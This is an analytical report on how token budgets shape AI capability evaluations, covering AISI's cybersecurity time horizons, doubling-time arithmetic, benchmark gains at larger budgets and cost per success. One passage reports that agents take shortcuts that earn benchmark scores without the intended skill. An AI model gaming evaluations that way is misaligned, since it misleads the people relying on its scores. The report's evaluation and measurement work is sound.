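This method calculates every horizon from one set of long runs. The wording suggests that AISI used it throughout. If so, the larger budget did not give its models a second attempt. Whether it had done so was the main uncertainty in Lyptus's rerun of GPT-5.3 Codex. McFadyen and colleagues used data from 71 tasks, with five runs per task for each model and a cap of 50 million tokens. The models learned whether they had solved the task.

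Runs still unfinished at 50 million tokens also count as failures, so even the 14-hour horizon depends on a cap.

Estimating how a model would do with 2.5 million tokens by cutting off a 50-million-token run at that point could exaggerate the effect of the budget. A model told it has 50 million tokens may explore more before committing to a plan, while one told it has only 2.5 million may try the most promising attack right away. The shortened run would then understate what the model could do under a real limit of 2.5 million tokens.

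Other methods try to infer when stopped runs would have succeeded. They usually assume that, among runs with the same known characteristics, the stopping point is unrelated to when the run would have succeeded, which *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) calls the standard assumption. A fixed cap satisfies it because every run has the same limit. Stopping runs that look hopeless would violate it, because those runs would be the least likely to succeed later.

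In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart using Bayesian fits to just 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. But new models also solved new tasks that were hard to predict from earlier results. Short runs may therefore be enough to rank models, but they are less reliable for estimating a horizon at a large budget.

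### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI explains the longer horizons by comparing the tokens each task needs with the time it takes a person. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, it found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. The cyber data come from 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, and the software data from 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025. In both sets, tasks that take people longer generally need more tokens.

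An average run includes wrong turns and repeated steps, so it can use far more tokens than the task requires. The successful run that used the fewest tokens is closer to the minimum. Its token count also rises with the time humans need for the task, so AISI attributes the pattern to the amount of work in a task and not just to inefficient agents.

The fewest tokens used in a successful run is an imperfect measure of how many a task needs, though. Agents solve short tasks more often, so those tasks have more successful runs to choose from, which tends to lower the minimum and would make the relation look steeper than it is. But tasks that no agent solved within the budget are missing, and they probably include some that need the most tokens, so their absence would make the relation look flatter.

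A fixed token cap can hide progress. Suppose, for illustration, that every task needs 1 million tokens per hour of human time. With unlimited tokens, an older model can do tasks of up to 3 hours and a newer one tasks of up to 20 hours. With 2.5 million tokens, neither can do tasks longer than 2.5 hours, so the evaluator sees no progress. With 50 million tokens, the older model reaches 3 hours and the newer one 20, a difference of 2.7 doublings.

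If the newer model needed half as many tokens for the same work, it would reach 5 hours on the small budget. The evaluator would then see one doubling, due entirely to greater efficiency.

McFadyen and colleagues estimate how performance on cyber tasks of average difficulty changed between the oldest and newest models in the data, which were released a year apart. The number of output tokens needed for tasks the models could solve fell to about a quarter. They estimate that the share of tasks a model solved in at least two of its five runs rose by about 49 percentage points, and that the success rate on tasks the models could solve rose by about 22 points.

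Greater efficiency mostly helps on a small budget, while the ability to solve harder tasks may only show on a large one. AISI found a steeper trend at 50 million tokens, which suggests the ability to solve harder tasks mattered more for the comparison. McFadyen and colleagues also ranked ten models by how much their cyber success rate rose for each tenfold increase in tokens, once they had begun to solve tasks. The ranking nearly matched the order of release, with a correlation of 0.944, where 1 would mean every newer model gained more than every older one.

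Jorgensen and colleagues help explain why a suite's overall success rate rises smoothly with the token budget. Successful runs on any one task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so that task's success rate rises over a fairly narrow range of budgets. The range varies by task, and averaging across tasks gives a smooth curve. Because each task's range is fairly narrow, several short attempts are a poor substitute for one long attempt when the task needs more tokens than any short attempt allows.

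### How well human time predicts the tokens needed

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, is one long task that needs a large token budget. It has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. AISI found that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of expert time.

But some long tasks need far fewer tokens. In AISI's May results, Mythos Preview solved all six of the narrow suite's longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. Each takes an expert at least 8 hours, so the model used no more than about 310,000 tokens per hour of human time, roughly a fifth of the figure for The Last Ones. Any tasks that Mythos Preview failed because it ran out of tokens must have been shorter than these six.

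The link between difficulty and token use can be even weaker in everyday programming. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and found that experts' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted token use. Token counts for tasks rated at under 15 minutes overlapped heavily with those for tasks rated at over an hour.

Those tasks cover a much narrower range than AISI's comparison. Only three had a rating of more than four hours, whereas METR's tasks run from about a second to 30 hours. A relation that is clear over such a wide range can be hard to see between 15 minutes and a few hours. The SWE-bench analysis also used the tokens agents typically consumed instead of the fewest tokens used in a successful run. Together, the results suggest that human time gives a rough idea of the token budget a task needs, but an evaluator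 can't rely on it to set the limit for an individual task.

### The exponent and its examples

AISI describes the relation as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor, and the exponent sets the size of the second factor. AISI adds that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task.

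The exponent and the examples don't obviously agree. If AISI fitted tokens to human time, the formula is

tokens = k × (human time)ᵃ

where k is a constant and a is the exponent. With a between 0.7 and 1.0, a task that takes 60 times as long needs 18 to 60 times as many tokens. Going from thousands to millions is closer to a thousandfold increase, which would require an exponent of about 1.7.

AISI may instead have fitted human time as a function of tokens. An exponent of 0.7 would then mean that the tokens needed grow with human time to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The table compares the readings, assuming that a one-minute task needs 15,000 tokens.

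| Relation | One hour | 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens fitted to time, exponent 0.7 | 260,000 | 3.5 million |
| Either direction, exponent 1.0 | 900,000 | 36 million |
| Time fitted to tokens, exponent 0.7 | 5.2 million | 1 billion |

Only the last row matches all three examples. But AISI's graph plots tokens against human time, and AISI writes that the tokens an agent needs grow in proportion to human time. Both suggest the first formula. AISI doesn't state the direction of the fit, and its published figures aren't enough to determine it.

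AISI more likely fitted tokens to human time and used loose round numbers as examples. If hour-long tasks needed millions of tokens even in the run that used the fewest, it would be hard to explain how Mythos Preview solved six long tasks within 2.5 million. The week-long example is also outside the data, since the longest task is 12 hours in AISI's suite and 30 in METR's. It may come from MirrorCode, the set of long programming tasks, where a model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. That 1 billion is the total for a very long run, not the minimum needed to solve a task.

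Scatter in the data further complicates the choice. When two quantities are only loosely related, fitting either one to the other gives a flatter line than the underlying relation. Even if tokens grew in exact proportion to human time, a fit in either direction could give an exponent below 1.

The exponent is positive in all of these readings, so a fixed cap tends to cut off long tasks first. The readings differ much more on how large a budget longer tasks need. For tasks 20 times as long, an evaluator would need about 8 times as many tokens under the first row of the table, 20 times as many under the second and 72 times as many under the third.

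### When a larger budget changes the doubling time

A larger budget can lengthen every horizon without changing the doubling time. Call the horizon at the large budget divided by the horizon at the small one the model's gain. For two models,

doublings at the large budget = doublings at the small budget + log₂( newer model's gain / older model's gain )

If both models have the same gain, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the trend line moves up and its slope stays the same. If the newer model gains more, the larger budget adds doublings over the same period, so the doubling time gets shorter. If the older model gains more, the doubling time gets longer.

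In an invented example, two models are released a year apart. With the small budget, the older one has a horizon of 20 minutes and the newer one 2 hours. This sixfold rise is 2.58 doublings in 12 months, or one doubling every 4.6 months. The table shows three possible results with the large budget.

| Older model | Newer model | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (gain of 3) | 14 hours (gain of 7) | 3.2 months |
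| 2 hours 20 minutes (gain of 7) | 14 hours (gain of 7) | 4.6 months |
| 2 hours 20 minutes (gain of 7) | 6 hours (gain of 3) | 8.8 months |

In the first row, the horizon rises 14-fold, or 3.81 doublings, between the two models. This makes the trend 47% steeper than with the small budget. AISI found it was 60% steeper. For that, the older model's horizon would have to be only about 48 minutes with the large budget, 2.4 times its horizon with the small one.

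METR (2026) discusses elasticity in a July note on metrics of model ability. Elasticity is a measure of such gains that doesn't depend on how much spending increased. It is the change in the logarithm of the score divided by the change in the logarithm of the spending. For a sevenfold gain in horizon from 20 times the tokens, the elasticity is ln 7 / ln 20, or 0.65, so doubling the tokens multiplies the horizon by about 1.6. For a threefold gain, the elasticity is 0.37.

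If returns follow a power law, each model's elasticity stays constant as the budget grows, so the doubling time depends on the budget whenever newer models have a different elasticity from older ones. With another twentyfold increase, to 1 billion tokens, the invented models in the first row would reach 3 hours and 98 hours, and the doubling time would fall to 2.4 months. It would keep falling at least until the newer model's gains began to level off. METR warns that a score at a fixed level of spending is unsatisfactory when returns do not plateau. Doubling times have the same problem if returns also differ between models.

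AISI's two published examples show similar gains from the larger budget, a factor of 7 for the best models and 6 for the other recent model. That difference adds only 0.2 of a doubling between the two, which would make the trend about 14% steeper. Most of the 60% increase in steepness must therefore come from older models that gained considerably less.

The two trend lines suggest that the oldest models gained little from the extra tokens. The lines are 2.8 doublings apart at the recent end. If the large-budget line is 60% steeper, the gap shrinks by 0.6 of a doubling for each doubling we go back on the small-budget line, so it would reach zero after 4.7 doublings, which is 10 to 14 months at The Decoder's rates. Before that point, the lines would imply that extra tokens made models worse, which is impossible when a run that has succeeded still counts as a success at every larger budget.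 The 60% difference therefore applies to roughly one year of models and can't be a constant ratio between the two trends.

Equal gains in the horizon also may not mean equal gains in ability. If cyber tasks had a flat stretch of difficulty like the one Nguyen and Fithian found in software, it would inflate the gains of older models with short horizons and make the difference between the two trends look smaller than it is.

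### How firm the 14 hours and the 60% are

The 80% horizon of 14 hours is longer than the longest task in the suite, which takes an expert 12 hours. At that horizon, the model should succeed on slightly more than 80% of 12-hour tasks, so the suite has no tasks long enough to show where the model's success rate falls below 80%. The estimate depends on failures on shorter tasks and the assumed shape of the curve.

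The 14-hour estimate probably depends partly on how strongly AISI's fit penalizes extreme curves. In May, AISI wrote that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate horizons. A penalty can produce a finite horizon even when a model passes almost every task, but with few failures to constrain the curve, the estimate could be much too low or too high.

The 2-hour horizon at the small budget is also hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, which is surprising for a model near a frontier whose 80% horizon is only 2 hours. Failures on shorter tasks must be lowering the fitted curve. According to AISI, about 8% of the tasks, or roughly six, needed at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them. A few unusual tasks could therefore strongly affect how much the horizon grows with the budget.

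The steeper trend is less sensitive to such errors than the horizon itself. A trend line covering one year would have 4.6 doublings at the small budget, where the doubling time is 79 days, and 7.4 at the large one. If the best model's true horizon at 50 million tokens were 7 hours instead of 14, the large-budget line would have 6.4 doublings and still be nearly 40% steeper than the small-budget line. If the true horizon were 28 hours, it would be about 80% steeper. This calculation changes only the last model's horizon. The fit includes few frontier models, so errors in several of their horizons could change the slope more.

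Lyptus's rerun of GPT-5.3 Codex gives some independent support for a large gain at one point in time, but it tested only one model, so it can't confirm that newer models gain more than older ones.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* partly supports AISI on that point. MIRI found that performance eventually levelled off in every release period and that the largest useful budget grew over time, but it found no consistent trend in how much models gained per token. Newer models could therefore gain more from a twentyfold increase because they keep improving for longer, even if they don't improve any faster. The result is compatible with a steeper trend at 50 million tokens, but it gives less reason to expect that the steeper capability curves McFadyen and colleagues found in cybersecurity will appear everywhere.

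AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. The 60% figure comes from cybersecurity tasks alone. AISI also has software data from METR that show how many tokens tasks need, but it did not use them to compare doubling times at two budgets.

Even 50 million tokens may not be enough to show what the models can do, because McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten were still improving on the cyber tasks at that limit. They counted a model as improving if its success rate was rising by at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, so some of the curves may have been almost flat. But AISI says that the latest models scored higher with more than 100 million tokens. If older models gain little over the same range, the doubling time at 100 million tokens would be shorter than the 40 to 50 days measured at 50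 million. AISI is now trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its evaluations by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve harder tasks.

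## Seven benchmarks tested with larger budgets

AISI's comparison of time horizons at two budgets covered only cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues also tested larger budgets in mathematics, programming, medicine and expert knowledge. Raising the budget above the usual level increased scores by about 12 percentage points on hard mathematics and on expert questions, but by almost nothing on medical advice. In programming, the gain depends on which budget is considered usual.

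### How the tests worked

The main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six had the same scaffold, prompts and token limits. McFadyen and colleagues brought the total to 12 models by adding existing AISI results on two cybersecurity tests, some of them from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

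| Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Completes jobs through a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes code in real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solves expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
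| HealthBench (hard set) | Responds to medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Finds and exploits weaknesses | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Attacks a simulated company network | 1 | 100 million |

When a run's record passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier steps with a summary the model wrote, so the run could continue.

Models could also submit up to 999 answers per run, whereas published evaluations that state a limit allow only one. After each submission, the scaffold prompted the model to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. The run ended if a second language model judged that three answers in a row meant the same thing.

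In the main experiment, each model did ten runs of every task. In five of them, the model received feedback after each submission on whether its answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct answer. (On HealthBench, the feedback was the number of points earned.) In the other five, it received only the message "Your answer has been saved". The cyber tests had five runs per task, all with feedback.

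### The success curve and the plateau test

For each run i, McFadyen and colleagues record its best score, s, and the number of tokens, κ, that it had used when it first reached that score. The run's score at a budget of t tokens is then

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The cumulative success curve is the average of S_i(t) over all runs. On pass-or-fail tasks, it is the share of runs that succeeded within t tokens. The curve can't fall, even if a model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

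To test whether a curve has reached a plateau, they measure its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope at the cap = ( success at the cap − success at half the cap ) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a slope below 1 counts as a plateau. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve has plateaued if doubling the token budget adds less than about 0.3 percentage points.

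A model can pass this test with very few late successes. Each model made 355 runs on the cyber tasks (71 tasks, five runs each), so one extra success between 25 and 50 million tokens gives a slope of 0.9, and two give 1.9. By this standard, all ten models' success rates were still rising at the cap, but two late successes would have been enough for each model to pass. On FrontierMath, which has only 12 tasks, one is enough.

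The test can also miss gains beyond the cap. If every task a model has yet to solve needs three times the cap, the curve will be flat at the cap and rise again at larger budgets.

### Which benchmarks gained

McFadyen and colleagues compared success at their caps with success at the budgets that published evaluations usually allow. Because some budgets grew far more than others, the last column below shows each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew.

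| Benchmark | Usual budget | Cap | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | about 12 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | about 6 points |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | about 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | about 1 point |
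| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | about 0.1 points |

TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, largely because its budget grew by 37%. Its rate of gain was close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the cap. On SWE-Bench Pro, the success rate hardly changed even though the budget nearly doubled.

The usual token budget for programming is hard to determine because published TerminalBench evaluations limit the time per task, to between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, and SWE-Bench Pro evaluations limit the number of turns, to between 50 and 250. McFadyen and colleagues found that their own runs had used 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens by those limits on TerminalBench and 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. They used the top of each range as the baseline for measuring gains.

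The gain is much larger when the starting budget is lower. AISI reports in its summary of this work that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator who allows only 1 million tokens would therefore underestimate these models at programming too.

The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the 11.7-point gain is only 1.4 problems out of 12. The gain also varied widely between models, with a spread of 11 points around the average. The two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while most later models kept improving up to larger budgets.

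AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit. That fits the results on the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and HealthBench. It fits less well with SWE-Bench Pro, where extra tokens helped less than expected even though models can run code, and with Humanity's Last Exam, where models gained 12 points without tools.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a model may use more tokens. The task may be bigger, in which case token use grows roughly in proportion to the task's length. Or the model may use more and more tokens on a task of the same size for a slightly better chance of success. Task size probably explains much of the cyber curve, because the tasks range up to 12 hours of expert time. Repeated attempts at the same question probably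 matter more on Humanity's Last Exam, where models kept gaining through 12 or 13 submissions.

### Why a flat curve may not show the model's ceiling

A run can end long before it uses up its token budget. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 69% of runs ended in a correct answer, 31% ended because the model kept repeating itself, and only 0.3% reached the 30-million-token cap. A higher cap could have changed the outcome of only those last runs. The flat curve shows that these models stopped producing new answers in this scaffold, but it doesn't show that they would have failed after 30 million tokens of useful work.

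HealthBench is similar, with at most 0.5% of runs reaching the cap. But on TerminalBench without feedback, 34% of runs used all their tokens, so the cap stopped far more runs that might have succeeded.

A different scaffold might have improved the results of the runs that ended early, for instance by making the model test its code again before resubmitting. McFadyen and colleagues tried only one simple scaffold and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. They also warn that the judge may have been stricter about repeated answers on some benchmarks than on others.

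Models also stop early even when they have budget left. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr gives the example of PostTrainBench, where a model has 10 hours on one GPU to train another model to do well on a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after about two to four hours on average. On RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research problems that METR uses, scores kept rising with more attempts as joelbkr and colleagues collected more data. They had expected the scores to level off quickly.

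### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher than an older one because it solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more consistently, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure these separately:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, which rules out a single lucky success.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within a model's reach.
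- Efficiency is the number of output tokens that a model needs to solve those tasks.

The table gives their estimates of the change from the oldest model to the newest, for tasks of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
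| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. On the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, reach improved more on harder tasks.

The efficiency figures are based on different tasks for different models, because newer models solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the tasks that every model could solve. On the 27 such cyber tasks, the number of tokens needed fell by about 60% instead of 75%. Results were much the same on the other benchmarks with enough shared tasks.

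A score at one budget combines reach, reliability and efficiency. Suppose three models attempt ten tasks with 1 million tokens each, and all score 50%:

- Model A solves the same five tasks every time and can't do the others.
- Model B solves each of the ten tasks half the time.
- Model C can solve all ten every time, but five of them take it 3 million tokens.

With a budget of 5 million tokens, Model C scores 100% and the other two still score 50%. If each model can make several attempts and keep the best, Model B also approaches 100%, while Model A stays at 50%. An evaluator who sees only the original scores can't tell these models apart. AISI now reports reach and reliability at several budgets, partly to distinguish a weak model from one that had too few tokens.

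If newer models also gain more from each extra token, a small fixed budget will understate progress more and more. The evidence that they do is strong on the cyber tasks, where newer models nearly always had steeper success curves, but weaker elsewhere. On both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, McFadyen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.6 between steepness and order of release, so the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of the 15 pairs. With six models in random order, a correlation at least that high would occur about 7% of the time. On the other three benchmarks, the correlation was 0.2 or less.

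### Feedback on wrong answers

In half of the main runs, models were given extra tokens and also told which of their answers were wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more than once raised the success rate by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by trying every option.

On SWE-Bench Pro, repeated submission raised scores by 16 points with feedback and 13 points without it. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded.

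Feedback also accounts for part of the 12-point gain from larger budgets on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. On FrontierMath, it was 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without, so feedback had little effect on the gain there.

McFadyen and colleagues think this kind of feedback is most realistic for work that a program can check, such as code or formal proofs. It is less realistic for expert questions, since people usually ask a model hard questions when they don't know the answer. Every run of the cyber tests included feedback, but it was probably less artificial there because an attacker can often see whether an exploit worked.

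Even the runs without feedback had an advantage, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, although the model did not know which one. Someone using the model would need a single final answer. Counting only the first or last submission lowered success rates on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. It made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

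The HealthBench gains from repeated submission are also doubtful because the language model that scored the answers was imprecise. Submitting more than once raised the share of runs above a fixed score by 14 percentage points, but the model's scoring errors had a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. If those errors were independent, the best of three equally good answers would score about 0.2 higher than a typical one through luck alone. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out on average, but they don't cancel when only the best score counts. The true inflation is probably smaller than 0.2, because the errors tended to cluster on the same questions. Scoring on Humanity's Last Exam was much more reliable, with one wrong answer accepted out of 2,186.

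Newer models tended to gain less from repeated submission on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench because they solved more tasks on the first try. But they gained more on *EdgeBench* (2026), which measures how much a model improves its score over two hours of work with feedback. The improvement was about eight times as large for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as for GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. A larger share of newer models' submissions also set new best scores.

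The two results are compatible because a model can't improve its result on a pass-or-fail task once it has passed, whereas a score that can keep rising leaves room for improvement. On HealthBench, the only one of the five main benchmarks with such a score, newer models seemed to gain slightly more from resubmitting.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

A budget of 10 million tokens allows one run of 10 million or ten separate runs of 1 million. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options on the main benchmarks, counting a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it. The last column gives the total budget above which ten runs did better than one.

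| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Ten runs do better from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |

Short runs are useful only if each has enough tokens to make progress on the task. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs did better than one only when each had at least 2.3 million tokens. Answering a medical question takes far less work, so ten attempts start to help at a very small token budget.

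The ten short runs and the one long run had the same total token allowance, but they probably used different numbers of tokens. On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, most unsuccessful runs ended because the model repeated itself, with most of the budget unused. Ten runs that each stop early can still use up to ten times as many tokens as one run that stops early. Part of the advantage of short runs on these two benchmarks therefore comes from starting again after the model gets stuck. Scoring errors also inflate the HealthBench figure, since ten runs give more chances of a lucky score.

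On all five benchmarks, the advantage of ten runs tended to be smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. An evaluator who replaces long runs with many short ones to save time could therefore underestimate the newest models most.

Counting any success among ten runs also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to about 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. METR's time horizons use the average success rate of individual runs, so they aren't comparable with a best-of-ten score.

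### Where newer models stand

None of the six models in the main experiment is still at the frontier, and newer versions have replaced several of the benchmarks. With 10 million tokens, the six models solved an average of 63% of the 12 public FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the current version of Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set. A larger budget could add at most two points, so Tier 4 can no longer show how well the best models use extra tokens.

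OpenAI now reports results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is two major versions later than the one McFadyen and colleagues used. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on HLE-Diamond, a variant of Humanity's Last Exam.

Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra in software engineering, 167 to 164, on an Epoch AI index of several benchmarks (Jaeho Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) gives Anthropic's results on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether the maintainers of open-source projects would accept a model's code. Fable 5.2 scored 45.3% at "High" effort and 49.1% at the top setting.

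The scaffold can affect a model's score far more than the effort setting does. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning benchmark with a standard scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

### What evaluators should report

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish success across a range of budgets instead of a single score. Where possible, evaluators should show whether gains come from reach, reliability or efficiency. To track progress over time, they should test old and new models under the same conditions and across the same wide range of budgets. They should also state how many answers a model may submit, what feedback it gets, and how they divide tokens between runs.

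McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources of published results on these benchmarks, including papers, company announcements and leaderboards. The token limit was missing from 42 of them, the number of runs per task from 34, and the number of submissions per run from 28.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) adds that evaluators should keep records of the runs and state which files and other resources the model could see. It examined 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks for shortcuts that earn a score without the intended skill. In paired comparisons, these shortcuts inflated scores by 0.45 to 1.00, and an increase of 1.00 could turn complete failure into a perfect score.

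Even a stated token budget can be ambiguous, because studies count tokens differently. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) distinguishes three methods:

- The total count includes everything the model reads at every step, as McFadyen and colleagues do.
- The effective count includes each piece of text only once, however often the model rereads it.
- The billed count includes reread text at a tenth of its length, because AI companies charge about a tenth of the normal price for it.

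Suppose a model reads 200,000 tokens of new text, rereads 9.5 million tokens of earlier text and writes 300,000 tokens. The run uses 10 million tokens by the total count, 1.45 million by the billed count and 500,000 by the effective count.

Some evaluators limit only the tokens a model writes, which makes an even larger difference. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million on one set of tests. Its output was about 1% of the total, so on similar tasks a limit of 1 million output tokens would allow about as much work as a limit of 100 million total tokens.

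## Very long tasks and the point where more tokens stop paying

An evaluator who publishes results at many budgets still has to choose the largest one, and any failure there might have become a success with more tokens. To study this, AISI and the security company Irregular raised the limits on part of their private cybersecurity tests in March 2026. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each consisting of one action by the model and its result. Both used scaffolds that condensed the record of earlier work so that long runs could continue. All the models solved more tasks with the larger limits, but those from November 2025 gained more than their predecessors.

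### A success rate that rises with every doubling

As in AISI's July results, about 8% of the tasks went unsolved until the budget passed 10 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points.

This means each further gain takes more tokens than the last. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points each. The first doubling adds 2 million tokens per attempt, while doubling from 50 million to 100 million would add 50 million for the same gain. Reaching 60% at this rate would take about 2.4 billion tokens.

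A logarithmic curve also never reaches a plateau that an evaluator could use as a stopping point. McFadyen and colleagues' plateau test would give this model a slope of about 18 at every budget, far above their threshold of 1. Real curves do eventually flatten, if only because a suite runs out of tasks that need more tokens.

The cost is manageable for tasks of this size. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to about $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. At AISI's average, five runs on each of the 71 tasks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed would cost about $3,550 per model. AISI says the expense comes from needing many tasks and several runs of each. It still had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and it could not separate the scaffold's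 contribution from the model's.

### Cost per success

Irregular proposed judging a budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard task, and tokens cost $1 per million. Five attempts would succeed after 4 million tokens, 20 after 8 million, 15 after 16 million and five after 40 million. The other 55 would never succeed. Each attempt stops when it succeeds or reaches its token budget.

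| Token budget | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5 | $495 | $99 |
| 10 million | 25 | $930 | $37 |
| 20 million | 40 | $1,620 | $41 |
| 50 million | 45 | $3,370 | $75 |

With 5 million tokens, the evaluator pays for 95 runs that stop too early to succeed. Doubling the budget to 10 million less than doubles the cost and produces five times as many successes, so the cost per success falls. Doubling it again to 20 million costs another $690 and produces 15 more successes. These cost $46 each, which is above the $37 average, so the average rises. The last five successes cost $350 each.

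AISI and Irregular found this fall and rise on their own difficult tasks. AISI attributes the rise to runs in which the model has already made a fatal error or met a problem it can't solve, because extra tokens only prolong those runs. It suggests that finding the lowest point of the curve can "maximise capability estimation without overspending".

Setting the token budget where cost per success is lowest suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a model is worth using, but it can badly underestimate the highest success rate the model can reach. In the example, cost per success is lowest at 10 million tokens, where the model succeeds 25% of the time, yet it reaches 45% with 50 million. Logarithmic growth makes such a gap likely, because each doubling of the budget adds about as many successes as the one before but costs up to twice as much. Additional successes therefore become more expensive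 than the average long before larger budgets stop producing them.

A company doing routine work can stop each attempt at the cheapest budget and start again. An attacker after a single valuable target might pay $350, so someone assessing that risk also needs to know about the last five successes. Starting again also works only on tasks that a short attempt can finish. When a set includes tasks that need longer attempts, the cheapest budget mostly reflects the easier tasks, and the model may never solve the others at that budget.

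### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour network attack, has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so testing with a small budget would make it look as if no model could finish it at all.

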